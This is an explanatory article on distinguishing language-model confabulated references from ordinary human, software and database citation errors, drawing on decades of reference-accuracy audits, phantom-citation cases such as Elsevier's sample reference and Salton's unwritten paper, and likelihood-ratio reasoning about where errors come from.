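# Telling machine confabulation apart from ordinary human citation error

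## What is a citation error, and what does it mean to say where it came from?

A citation error is a fault in the way one document refers to another. Scholars, lawyers, students and government bodies cite earlier works so that readers can find them and check the claims that rest on them, and people have made mistakes for as long as they have cited. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, writers have also been able to ask programs for references, some of which are to works that don't exist. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a check by the news team of the journal *Nature*, which suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid references generated by AI. Many readers now take a false reference as a sign that the author used AI, but whether it is one depends on the kind of error and on what else could have caused it.

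### One reference, damaged four ways

A reference is the entry that identifies a cited work through separate fields. The one below is real. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026), a study of reference lists in computing education, cites it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authors | Maxim Topaz, Nir Roguin, Pallavi Gupta, Zhihong Zhang, Laura-Maria Peltonen |
| Year | 2026 |
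| Title | Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers |
| Venue | *The Lancet*, volume 407, issue 10541 |
| Pages | 1779–1781 |
| DOI | 10.1016/S0140-6736(26)00603-3 |

The DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that the publisher registers for the article. The fields overlap a good deal, so a reader could find this article from the title alone, from the DOI, or from the volume and page.

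Because of that overlap, a small error does little harm. If the first author's name is misspelled "Toppaz", any reader will still find the article. If the year is changed to 2025, a reader who looks in the 2025 volumes won't find it, but the title and the DOI will still lead to it. Both are bibliographic errors, which are wrong or missing fields in a reference to a work that exists.

If those two slips were corrected but the five authors were replaced with three made-up names, "A. Keller, D. Osei and R. Lindqvist", the DOI would still open the right article, but the entry would credit the wrong people. This would be a hybrid reference, which combines correct fields from a real work with invented or borrowed ones. Denny and colleagues found a published example that gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a 2023 paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent scholars who did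 not write it.

In the last kind of damage, the reference has the real authors but an invented title, say "Phantom references in nursing journals: a ten-year audit". If the DOI and page numbers are intact, this is also a hybrid, because they lead to the *Lancet* article. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a similar reference, with the correct identifier of a real preprint, an invented author list and an altered title. Anyone who checked only the identifier would have passed it. Without the DOI and page numbers, the entry no longer identifies any article and becomes a non-existent reference, which is a reference to a work that nobody ever published or otherwise made available. Some writers call these ghost, phantom or mysterious citations. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, points out that whether a work exists has nothing to do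 with its quality. A retracted article exists, and so does one from a paper mill, a business that sells places on the author lists of papers.

A reference can also be correct in every field and still mislead. Someone who cited the *Lancet* article as an audit of law journals would make a quotation error, which is a citation of a real work that does not say what the citing text claims. Comparing the reference's fields against a database would not catch this. Researchers have long studied quotation errors separately from errors in bibliographic details, which *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, a review of earlier studies, excludes. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts quotation errors into nine categories, from factual slips that are fairly easy to spot to misreadings that only a reader who understands the cited evidence would notice. It reports published examples of every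 category except the leftover one, "Other".

Bibliographic errors are hard to separate from hybrid references, and the usual vocabulary makes it harder. Denny and colleagues show a reference to a real brain-imaging study that omits two of its six authors, both from near the start of the list. A tired person could easily make that mistake. But *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check references, lists omitted authors among its "hallucinations", a word for what language models do. Using that label assumes where the error came from before anyone has investigated. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, another such benchmark, raise the same doubt about references that give a real work the wrong venue. They found that whether inaccurate references to real works are counted affects which checking program performs best, and that conferences have not agreed on a definition.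 Denny and colleagues reserve "hallucinated" for references with verifiably fabricated information, which excludes incomplete but otherwise correct entries. That is an improvement, but "fabricated" still hints at how the error arose, so it is safer to describe an error by what is wrong with the reference's fields.

An unmatched reference is one that an automated search failed to find, whether or not the work exists. The first version of İlter's audit reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to no digital object. İlter then read the same bibliographies from the authors' source files and found that 13 of 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14%, were fabricated. Most of the original figure came from the audit's software, which had garbled references while extracting them from PDF files.

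### Confabulation

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction, so it can produce a reference as a likely sequence of names, words and numbers without looking it up in a catalogue. Many current systems also search the web or a database before they write.

Most studies call the false output of language models "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and that these models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false details that a person produces without realising they are false.

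*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man whose memory is impaired by damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry says correctly that he is married with four children. When asked how long he has been married, he answers four months, though it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says that they are adopted, which is also false. Henry believes what he says, so he is not lying. He fills the gap in his memory with something plausible given what he does remember.

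Researchers disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Bortolotti prefers to define it as a claim without proper grounds, since a person who has no access to the evidence may still be right by accident. Applied to language models, that definition would include a correct reference that a model produced without looking anything up. Machine confabulation, as a type of citation error, is narrower and includes only false references, or false fields in references, that a language model generated.

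In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) limit the analogy to observable behaviour, the filling of gaps with coherent material, and stress that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. They also wouldn't use the word for a model that repeats an error from its training text, which they consider merely misinformed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* similarly restricts "confabulation" to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may name the right variant of a protein on one run and the wrong one on the next. These distinctions matter to people who build and test models, but a reader with only the finished reference cannot draw them, so the broad sense of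 the word is more practical here.

The phrase "without intent to deceive" describes the model's output, not the person who pastes that output into a brief or a thesis. That person may have acted innocently, carelessly or dishonestly.

### Three questions about one error

People who find a bad reference tend to treat three questions as one: whether the reference is wrong, what produced the error, and whether anyone is at fault. Almost any combination of answers is possible, as these invented cases show.

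| Case | Is the reference wrong? | What produced the error? | Is anyone at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks a chatbot for ten sources, then finds and reads them all. Every detail is correct. | No | There is no error, though a model supplied the references | No |
| A historian cites a regional report from 1962 that no database lists. | No | There is no error, only a failed search | No |
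| A chemist types 2018 for 2019. | Yes, a bibliographic error | A slip of the hand | Hardly |
| In 2015 an author makes up a study to prop up a weak claim. | Yes, a non-existent reference | Deliberate invention | Yes, seriously |
| A biologist who has read every source asks a model to put the list into a journal's style. The output has two wrong authors, and she does not reread it. | Yes, a hybrid reference | A model | Yes, for carelessness |
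| A publisher's software garbles a correct reference after the author has approved it. | Yes, in the online record | Publisher processing | Not the author |

The most serious fault in the table involves no AI, and the student's heavy use of AI leads to no error. Readers can sometimes judge fault without knowing where an error came from. An author who cites a work without trying to find it has failed to check, whether the title came from a chatbot or a colleague. However, Jeremiah (2026), in *Broken citation or academic misconduct?*, advises readers to establish what kind of error they have before they accuse anyone.

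### Where an error can come from

Attribution means inferring what produced an error. Sometimes a direct trace makes this easy, such as a link in the document that contains a chatbot's tag. Without such a trace, at least eight origins are possible.

- Typing: a wrong digit, a lost letter.
- Memory: an author half-remembers a paper, or merges two similar ones into a third that does not exist. Tay lists both among the ways in which people made ghost references before language models.
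- Copying from another paper's reference list, mistakes included.
- Reference software: Jeremiah cites studies that found errors in EndNote, Mendeley, RefWorks and Zotero, particularly when users import details from web pages.
- Database or publisher processing: Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them the printed paper was right and the database's copy of the reference was wrong.
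- Deliberate invention by a person.
- A model asked to find sources: a 2026 article in the *International Dental Journal* cited a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac under an altered title, with *Nature* as the venue and a DOI that did not lead to it. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that the reference came from a language model's suggestion.
- A model asked only to format, translate or polish: Naddaf and Quill note that authors in a hurry may not realise that the model has reworded titles, changed DOIs or added references.

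Processing errors can affect many citations without any careless author or language model being involved. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (Kriváchy, 2025) examines the data feed that Springer Nature uses to send article details to other services. For online-only journals, the feed gives every article a starting page of 1, and in most formats it omits the article number that should identify the article. Kriváchy argues that, most likely for this reason, databases credit many citations to article number 1 of the volume instead of the article that was cited. In both *Scientific Reports* and *Nature Communications*, five of the ten most cited articles are number 1 in their volume.

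"Human or AI?" is therefore too coarse a question. It leaves out software that is neither, and it groups authors who asked a model for sources and may never have seen any of them with authors who had read all their sources and used a model to format the references. It also assumes that each error has a single origin. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) studied 100 false references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found that one of them also appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint by other people. Ansari concludes that a language model had probably learned the false entry from that preprint and reproduced it. That is possible, but Tay doubts that such errors are common enough in training text to have much influence on what models generate. A simpler explanation is that the NeurIPS authors copied the entry from the preprint by hand,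 in which case a person put the error into their paper, whatever had first produced it.

### Weighing one origin against another

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose an article begins on page 1181, and two papers citing it both give 1187. The later author may have copied the earlier reference or made the same slip independently. Copying would make this match nearly certain. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, put the chance of an independent match at 1 in 10,000, which would make the match about 10,000 times as likely under copying. That ratio is too high. There are 10,000 four-digit strings, but a slip in a single digit can produce only 36 wrong numbers, nine for each position. If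 all 36 are equally likely, the ratio is about 36. That is still good evidence of copying, and their conclusion easily holds, because one wrong page number appeared 78 times in citations of the famous physics paper they studied.

A ratio of 36 makes copying 36 times as probable as an independent slip only if the two were equally common to begin with. If slips were 36 times as common as copying, the two explanations would now be equally probable. When two origins produce a particular error equally often, the ratio is 1 and the error doesn't help in choosing between them.

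The ratio also compares only two explanations at a time, so the result depends heavily on which two are chosen. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *ChatGPT hallucinates fake but plausible scientific citations at a staggering rate* argues that if a language model didn't produce a false reference with real authors, a real journal and a well-formed DOI, someone must have collected the real parts by hand and made up the rest. A model is surely the better explanation of those two. But the comparison leaves out an author who merged two papers in memory, and one who copied the entry from somebody else's list. If the entry was copied, the argument could be right that a model first produced it, but that wouldn't show whether anyone used AI on the document being examined.

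## What mistakes do people make when they cite?

To judge whether an error points to a language model, one needs to know how often people make it on their own. Doctors, librarians and journal editors had counted reference errors for decades before ChatGPT appeared. In medical journals, they typically found errors in a fifth to a third of references. Most of the errors were small, and they occurred most often in authors' names.

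### How an audit works

De Lacey, Record and Wade (1985), in *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?*, took the first issue of 1984 from six journals. They marked every passage that quoted, summarised or referred to someone else's work, and randomly chose 50 from each journal. De Lacey or Record compared each passage with its source, while Wade, a librarian, graded any errors in the reference itself. An error was major if it stopped a reader from identifying the source immediately, and minor otherwise. A reference with errors of both kinds counted once, as major. They couldn't check sources that were unavailable through ordinary interlibrary loan, so they thought their results were probably too low.

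Errors appeared in 24% of the references, and about a third of them were major. The major errors were in the journal's title, the volume or the page numbers, and the minor ones were in the article's title or an author's name or initials. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had 4 faulty references out of 50 and the *British Journal of Surgery* had 23. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide, even with samples as small as 50.

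Auditors disagree about which errors are major. Vargas-Origel, Gómez-Martínez and Vargas-Nieto (2001), in *The accuracy of references in paediatric journals*, counted a missing or misspelled author as minor. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, an audit of the *Journal of Indian Association of Paediatric Surgeons*, counted a wrong first author as major.

The measured error rate depends even more on which fields of a reference are checked. *Accuracy of Cited References* (Buchanan, 2006) reports that when the librarian James Sweetland pooled four large studies from the 1970s, names were wrong in 15% of the references, but 28% had an error of some kind. Most later studies that checked only the journal title, year, volume and pages found errors in 2 to 4% of references. An overall error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the fields checked.

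### Names go wrong most often

Mohta was able to check 106 of the 114 references in one issue of the journal and found errors in 29 of those 106 (27%). Buchanan checked 5,460 references from 204 articles in three chemistry journals and found errors in 507 (9.3%).

| Field | Mohta: errors in 106 references | Buchanan: errors in 5,460 references |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 7 | 201 |
| Co-authors | 27 | Not checked |
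| Article title | 1 | Not checked |
| Journal title or abbreviation | 3 | 54 |
| Year | 1 | 30 |
| Volume | 1 | 134 |
| Pages | 4 | 88 |

The rates in the two columns are not comparable. Mohta counted every error, so a single reference could add to several rows, and 34 of the 44 errors were in author names. Buchanan recorded at most one error per reference and checked the name first, which slightly inflates the top row. Name errors are still the most common type in both columns.

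Other medical audits have similar results. Vargas-Origel and colleagues drew 100 references at random from each of four paediatric journals and found errors in 119 of the 400. Only eight of those were major: three wrong volumes, three wrong first pages and two wrong years. Names and initials made up 62% of the minor errors, and article titles most of the rest. Most of the faulty references had a single error, though 12 had three or more, and one had six. In *Author, verify your references!*, Putterman and Lossos found that 76% of errors in two Israeli medical journals were in the authors or the title. In the largest of these audits, *How accurate are the references in Emergency Medical Journal?*, Raja and Cooper checked all 2,561 citations that the *Emergency Medicine Journal* printed in 2003. They found errors in 19%, and major ones in 8%.

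Unsurprisingly, people get names wrong more often than years. An article with six authors has six surnames and perhaps ten initials to copy, but only four digits in its year. Slips in names are also harder to notice, because almost any spelling could be somebody's surname, whereas a misspelled word in a title looks wrong.

Some errors in other fields have specific causes. Buchanan found that many of the wrong journal titles came from *Chemical Communications*, which had changed its name several times. *Angewandte Chemie* opens its review articles with a full-page diagram, and some authors took the next page for the first. One crystallography journal puts a section letter before its volume number, which may help explain why volume errors were so common in this sample. Anyone who knows these journals can recognise such errors as human, because a person could make them by misreading the printed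 page.

### What a wrong name looks like

The name errors in Buchanan's sample were misspelled surnames, wrong initials, missing accents, and references that gave someone other than the first author. The 2015 review *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* has several name errors in its own reference list: "Puttermann" for Putterman, "Yaday" for Yadav, "Daluisiki" for Daluiski and "Souza" for De Souza. All four references still lead to the right article. The first three errors look like typing slips, and the last looks like software failing to treat "De" as part of the surname. But the printed list doesn't show whether the authors, their software or the publisher caused each error.

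Human errors can also be much stranger. In 1887 a Czech medical journal published an article whose title began "O uplavici" ("On dysentery"). Someone who wrote an abstract of it mistook those words for the author's name, accidentally crediting a real article to a person who never existed. As de Lacey and colleagues recount, an American indexer credited "Uplavici O" with a doctorate in 1910, and the name survived in the literature for about 50 years.

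These counts have a serious limitation for comparing people with language models. The 22 wrong co-author names in Mohta's audit could include anything from a missing initial to the name of a complete stranger, because the audit doesn't grade how wrong each name was. Buchanan also counts a missing accent and the wrong person in the same category. The audits show that people often make mistakes in author fields, but not how often they replace a whole author list with unrelated people. If someone defends a reference with five wrong authors by saying that a quarter of references contain errors anyway, they are relying on a figure that consists mostly of much smaller mistakes.

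### Citations in law

*Mitigating Citation Errors in the Interlibrary Loan System* (Dewey and Zopfi-Jordan, 2023) reports that most academic disciplines have long had high rates of citation error. American law reviews are a rare exception, which the paper attributes to careful cite-checking, in which editors compare footnotes with their sources before publication. This suggests that ordinary bibliographic errors survive mainly because nobody checks for them.

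Lawyers also make citation errors in court filings, which don't go through a law review's editors. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested whether AI programs could find false citations that the researchers had planted in excerpts from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. One program also found more than ten typing errors that the lawyers had made. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as "216 F.3d 659", but the case is in volume 276 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. Another quoted "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" where the source has "of" instead of "over". These examples show that lawyers made such errors before language models were in common use, but they don't give a rate, since the researchers weren't trying to count them.

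### When the source doesn't support the claim

Quotation errors are harder to count than bibliographic errors, because the auditor has to read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. (In this research, "quotation" includes paraphrases and summaries.) De Lacey and colleagues found misquotations in 15% of their sample. Some were trivial, such as "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Others were misleading because they left something out. One article gave a death rate of 8% for correctly treated patients with liver abscesses, but that rate applied only to patients with a single abscess. The rate was 71% for those with several. In the worst cases, the source had almost nothing to do with the claim. One letter cited two sources for a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and one of them never mentioned the condition.

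Three reviews have combined the medical studies, and their results seem to disagree. Jergas and Baethge (2015) pooled 28 studies and reported a total error rate of 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) covered 15 studies and reported a total of 14.5%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covered 46 studies with about 32,000 quotations and reported a total of 16.9%, with major errors at 8.0% and minor errors at 7.8%.

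Most of the difference comes from the denominator. An article may cite the same reference several times, for different claims, but many of the original studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references. Mogull's 15 studies had 804 wrong quotations and 3,337 references, which gives 24.1%. The four studies that reported both numbers had 1.66 quotations for every reference. Using that ratio to estimate the missing quotation counts gives a total of about 5,535 quotations, which lowers the error rate to 14.5%. Baethge and Jergas made the same kind of adjustment in 2025. When they applied it to the 28 studies from their first review, the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%, almost exactly the new figure, so authors had not become more careful in the ten years between the two reviews.

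The adjustment probably lowers error rates too much. Suppose a study checked only one quotation for each of its 100 references and found 20 wrong. Multiplying the denominator by 1.66 would add 66 quotations that nobody had checked and lower the error rate from 20% to 12%. Mogull notes that several studies did record only one quotation per reference, and some of them chose the worst. In the 2025 review, the studies that needed the adjustment had a rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the rest. Undoing the adjustment brings the lower figure back to roughly 20%, so the adjustment may account for much of the gap. Baethge and Jergas consider their overall figure more likely too low than too high.

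The measured error rate also depends on what auditors count as an error. Some count it as an error when an author cites a review article for a finding that belongs to an earlier study, even if the finding is reported correctly. Leaving out these secondary citations lowered the 2015 total from 25.4% to 21.5%. Auditors also disagree about small errors. In the one study that measured agreement separately for major and minor errors, two people judging the same quotations agreed poorly on minor errors.

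Some of the variation between studies is real. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals that were done only a year or two apart and found rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. The two journals that appeared in both studies had nearly the same rate each time (22.8% and 20.0% for one, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other), so the overall gap may come from the other journals in the samples. An average for the whole of medicine is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of any one journal, and even less reliable for an individual author.

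Other fields have comparable rates. The 2015 review describes an ecology study in which 7.2% of 306 references did not support the claim and another 11.1% were ambiguous. *History's Footnote Problem* (Douma, 2023) describes a newly published history article in which a quarter of the citations failed to support the text. Douma, a historian, thought that rate high but not improbable, and mentions that footnotes can get switched when an author revises a paragraph. Baethge and Jergas also name revision as a cause, along with haste and misreading. Their 2015 review also lists wishful reading and references that authors add to please a reviewer or credit a colleague.

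### Have people become more careful?

Baethge and Jergas found no clear change in the rate of quotation errors from 1984 to 2022. They conclude that the rate has stayed constant, but their estimate of the trend, though almost exactly flat, is too imprecise to establish that. Given their margin of error, a rate of 17% could have fallen to about 13% over ten years, or risen to about 20%, without their method detecting it. A large, steady improvement is unlikely, however. They also remark that theirs may be among the last estimates that AI has barely affected, which makes it useful as a baseline.

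Bibliographic error rates show no clear improvement over time, though this comparison is even rougher because the journals and rules differ between studies. The pooled studies from the 1970s found errors in 28% of references, de Lacey and colleagues found 24% in 1984, Vargas-Origel and colleagues found 30% in 1999, and Mohta found 27% in 2008.

### Errors that software makes

By the 2000s, many authors no longer typed their references. They took them from a database or used a reference manager, a program that stores references and formats them for a particular journal. This prevents some typing errors but introduces other errors, even when no language model is involved.

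Google Scholar builds its records with parsers, programs that scan a web page or document and identify the title, author and other details. For *Types of Errors Hiding in Google Scholar Data*, Sauvayre (2022) extracted 281 of these records in 2017 with a program called Publish or Perish, then checked them by hand. At least one author was wrong or missing in 53 of 273 records (19.4%), the title was wrong in 57 of 274 (20.8%), and the year was wrong in 31 of 274 (11.3%).

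Missing authors were by far the most common name error. The records left out 104 authors and wrongly added 20. Some gave the name of a journal or the title of the author's own book in place of the author. Most of the faulty titles were incomplete, but some included an ISBN or the price of the book, and others joined parts of two chapters from the same book into one title. Most of the faulty years were missing, and others were off by 1, 3, 7 or 100 years. An author who pasted one of these records into a paper could cite a real work under a title that doesn't exist.

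These rates shouldn't be applied to Google Scholar as a whole. All 281 records were for documents that cited one of two works about false positives in brain imaging. More than a quarter were theses, reports, blog posts and other documents outside journals and books, whose records tended to have more errors. Sauvayre calls the study a kind of stress test. The finding that 99.3% of records had at least one error depends heavily on the publisher field, where Google Scholar usually put the name of a website. These are also errors in database records, and nobody has shown how many of them authors would have corrected before publishing.

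Subscription databases introduce some errors into references and correct others, so a database's version of a reference can be more or less accurate than the printed one. Buchanan found that Science Citation Index Expanded had failed to link 198 of the 5,460 chemistry references to the right article because of its own errors, mostly because it had left the reference out. SciFinder Scholar, a chemistry database, had introduced 30 copying errors, 29 of them in names. But Science Citation Index Expanded had also corrected 46% of authors' errors, including half of the wrong names.

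Converting citations from one style to another can also introduce errors. Journals differ in whether they want full names or initials, how many authors to list before "et al.", and which words to capitalise. A program that reformats a name has to identify where the surname begins, and it can easily get this wrong with names such as "de Lacey". *MEDLINE citation tool accuracy* reports 81 errors in 30 ready-made citations from PubMed and 171 in 30 from Ovid, both services for searching medical literature. Many were matters of style. For example, 22 of the 30 PubMed citations had the wrong capitalisation in the journal's name, which wouldn't stop a reader from finding the article. An error in a reference manager can do more harm, because the program will repeat a wrong name every time the author cites the work.

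### Human and software errors compared

The percentages below come from different samples and have different denominators, so they give only a rough sense of scale. Auditors rarely found out why a particular error had occurred, so the causes given are the likely ones.

| Error | Typical form | How often | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author names | Misspelled surname, wrong initial, missing co-author | 15% of references in four studies from the 1970s | Typing, copying from another list, a faulty database record |
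| Article title | Missing or changed words | 1 of 106 references in paediatric surgery; 20.8% of Google Scholar records in one small sample | Retyping, an incomplete record |
| Journal title | An old name or a wrong abbreviation | 1.0% of references in chemistry | A journal that changed its name |
| Year | One wrong digit | 0.5% in chemistry; 2 of 400 in paediatrics | Typing |
| Volume | A wrong digit or a missing section letter | 2.5% in chemistry; 3 of 400 in paediatrics | Typing, unusual numbering |
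| Pages | A later page given as the first, or a wrong digit | 1.6% in chemistry | Typing, misreading the layout |
| Major quotation error | The source doesn't support the claim | 8.0% of quotations in medicine | A misread or unread source, a reference displaced in revision |
| Minor quotation error | A lost qualification or a slightly wrong number | 7.8% of quotations in medicine | Haste, oversimplifying |
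| Secondary citation | A review cited in place of the original study | 5.3% of quotations in medicine | Relying on the review |
| Formatting | A journal name with the wrong capitals | 22 of 30 PubMed citations | Automatic conversion |

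## Did people cite works that do not exist before language models?

People cited works that do not exist before language models, though far less often than they misspelled names. A non-existent reference is therefore weaker evidence of AI use than it would otherwise be. Researchers have traced a few of these older references to ordinary causes.

### A sample reference that authors forgot to delete

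By 2017, papers had cited an article that Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a reference. The sample reference credited J. van der Geer, J.A.J. Hanraads and R.A. Lupton with "The art of writing a scientific article", published in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, noticed it in an Elsevier journal's instructions for authors and searched for the article because he had a former colleague called John van de Geer. He found no such article. An Italian journal had almost the same name, but it started only in 2002 and so could not have published a volume 163 in 2000. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports 398 records of papers citing the article in the citation database Web of Science.

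Nearly 90% of these papers were in conference proceedings, and nearly two thirds of those were in Procedia, an Elsevier series in which the conference organisers are responsible for peer review. Harzing worked out the cause after finding one conference's template still online. The template was a complete sample article ending with the van der Geer reference, and authors were supposed to replace all of the text with their own. Some had probably kept the reference as a model and forgotten to delete it. Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contained it, so the mistake was rare and became noticeable only because the series was so large.

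A leftover line in the reference list does little harm, but many papers also cited the phantom as evidence. Harzing could read 12 of the 20 most cited papers in the set, and eight of them used the phantom to support a statement that had nothing to do with scientific writing. Harzing suspects that numbered references are partly responsible, perhaps together with a bug in typesetting software. If the sample reference stays at number 1 in the list, a sentence that the author marked [1] to cite their own first source will cite the phantom instead.

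Later cases fit that explanation. The count had passed 500 by Harzing's update, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019). Harzing read 11 of the 19 journal articles that had cited the phantom in 2018 and 2019. Eight used it to support an unrelated claim, and in six of those it was first in the reference list. For *The “phantom reference”* (2017), Retraction Watch contacted several authors who had cited the phantom, and all of them called the citation a mistake. One thought the phantom had somehow replaced a similar reference.

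Most readers who came across one of these papers today would suspect a chatbot, because the title and journal are plausible but the paper couldn't support the claim it is cited for.

### The paper Gerard Salton never wrote

Gerard Salton was a leading researcher in information retrieval, the study of how to search large collections of documents. Researchers often credit him with the vector space model, which represents documents and queries as lists of numbers so that a program can compute how similar they are. Many also cite an overview called "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval", supposedly from 1975, but Dubin (2004) shows in *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote* that no such article ever appeared. Some citations place it in the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science* and others in *Communications of the ACM*.

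Dubin concludes that people had confused two real articles from 1975, one in each journal. The one in *Communications* was *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing* (Salton, Wong and Yang, 1975). It proposed a way to choose the words used to index a document, and used vectors mainly to explain the calculations. According to Dubin, Salton seems not to have called the vector space a model of information retrieval in print until 1979, and first set out that model in full in a 1989 book. But researchers had come to associate the idea with 1975, so they assumed that someone had published a description of it around then, and the false title fits the paper they expected to find.

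Even some of Salton's own colleagues, who knew the field well, cited the nonexistent paper. The citation also appears in a few of the last articles that list Salton as a co-author. Dubin doesn't blame Salton, since those articles came out close to or shortly after Salton's death.

The phantom now has its own database records. BibBase, a website that hosts publication lists, has an entry for the false title with volume 18, issue 11 and pages 613–620 of *Communications*. Those numbers belong to the real article on indexing, so the entry is a hybrid reference. A reader who follows them will find a real paper by the same three authors, but not the overview that the citing author had in mind. An author who instead gives only the false title, the year and the other journal has cited a work that doesn't exist.

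Experts first produced the false title by going from familiar associations to a likely title. A language model trained on many mentions of Salton, vector spaces and 1975 could easily generate the same title in much the same way. The plausibility of a false title is therefore weak evidence that a machine produced it.

### Students who made up sources

The Elsevier and Salton phantoms spread by accident, but some people invented references deliberately. In 1999 the researcher Donald McCabe asked American students whether they had ever cheated in various ways, including "fabricating or falsifying a bibliography". Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* reports that 11% of the students surveyed there admitted to this at least once, compared with 23% at other universities without an honour code and 16% at universities with one. About half of the students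 in each group didn't consider it serious cheating.

These percentages can't be turned into a rate of non-existent references, because they count students and because "falsifying" could include listing a real book that the student never opened. Duke University's surveys can't give that rate either, since they combine invented bibliographies with invented laboratory data. Duke Today's *Better Training Appears to Reduce Student Cheating* (2012) reports that a third fewer students did either in 2011 than in 2005, and partly credits compulsory writing courses that taught citation. Both universities treated false bibliographies as a familiar form of cheating long before chatbots could write them, so a teacher who finds an invented source in an essay can't rule out that the student made it up.

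### Untraceable references at eight conferences

The best figures on how common references to nonexistent works were come from *GHOSTCITE*, in which Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references, which people then looked up by hand. More than half of the flagged references were valid, and another 490 were to websites, code and other non-academic material. Of the rest, nobody could trace 603, and 136 described a real work wrongly, usually under a different title. Together these are about one in 3,000 of all the references.

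Of all the papers, 604 (1.07%) contained at least one of these 739 references. The yearly share stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, averaging 0.89%, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. The rate barely changed in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was already available, so a little under 1% is a reasonable baseline for these conferences. If the older causes continued at that rate, they would account for roughly half of the affected papers in 2025.

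The baseline includes real works with wrong titles, so the rate for untraceable references alone must be lower. Even an untraceable work may exist. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misclassified some internal or poorly indexed papers, and they suggest that some authors cited work that outsiders could not access.

One older example is hard to explain that way. A paper at the 2022 USENIX Security conference cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", with no authors, as appearing in the proceedings of a 2021 conference on operating systems. Xu and colleagues searched the complete proceedings and found no such paper. The citing paper predates ChatGPT's release, so a chatbot is a very unlikely source. Its authors may have known of a manuscript that never appeared at that conference, or remembered a real paper under the wrong name, but nobody has established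 which.

Xu and colleagues are more confident about a reference in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, which credits "Alex Brown and James Wilson" with an article on watermarking source code in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. They consider the generic names and plausible journal clear signs of a language model. A model may well be the most likely source in 2025, but a person wrote Elsevier's sample reference, which also had a plausible title and journal.

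Their most repeated example, cited by sixteen papers, is "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The paper, by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, is real, but the conference's page gives its title as "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Xu and colleagues found that the cite button on OpenReview, a website where conferences review and publish papers, returned the wrong title, and they think it may be the source of the error. Authors who relied on the button would all have made the same mistake without inventing anything or copying from each other.

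### What identical misprints reveal

Authors also repeat errors by copying them from earlier papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury, whose argument about matching page numbers is discussed above, used these repeated errors to estimate how often people copy references. When many papers share an error, their references probably have a common source.

Simkin and Roychowdhury studied the citation record of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. They counted 196 misprints in about 4,300 citations. If all 196 authors had made their own slips, most of the misprints would have been different, but only 45 were distinct, and one appeared 78 times. They assumed that the first author to make each misprint had used the original paper and that the other 151 had copied the citation. On that assumption, 45 of the 196, or 23%, used the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury treat this as an upper limit, since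 some of the 45 probably also copied and made a new slip while doing so.

To allow for that, they built a simple model. Each new author takes the reference from the original with probability *R*, and otherwise copies it from a paper that already cites it. In either case the author adds a new misprint with a small probability. New misprints appear at a steady rate, while copying multiplies the old ones, so the ratio of total to distinct misprints depends on how much people copy. If *N* is the number of citations, *T* the total number of misprints and *D* the number of distinct ones, the model gives:

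*R* = (*D* / *T*) × (*N* − *T*) / (*N* − *D*)

For the physics paper, *R* is 0.22. In other words, if about four in five authors copy, each new misprint ends up in about five papers. Early authors had few misprints to copy, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.17. These estimates are the basis for the often repeated claim that only about 20% of citing authors read the original.

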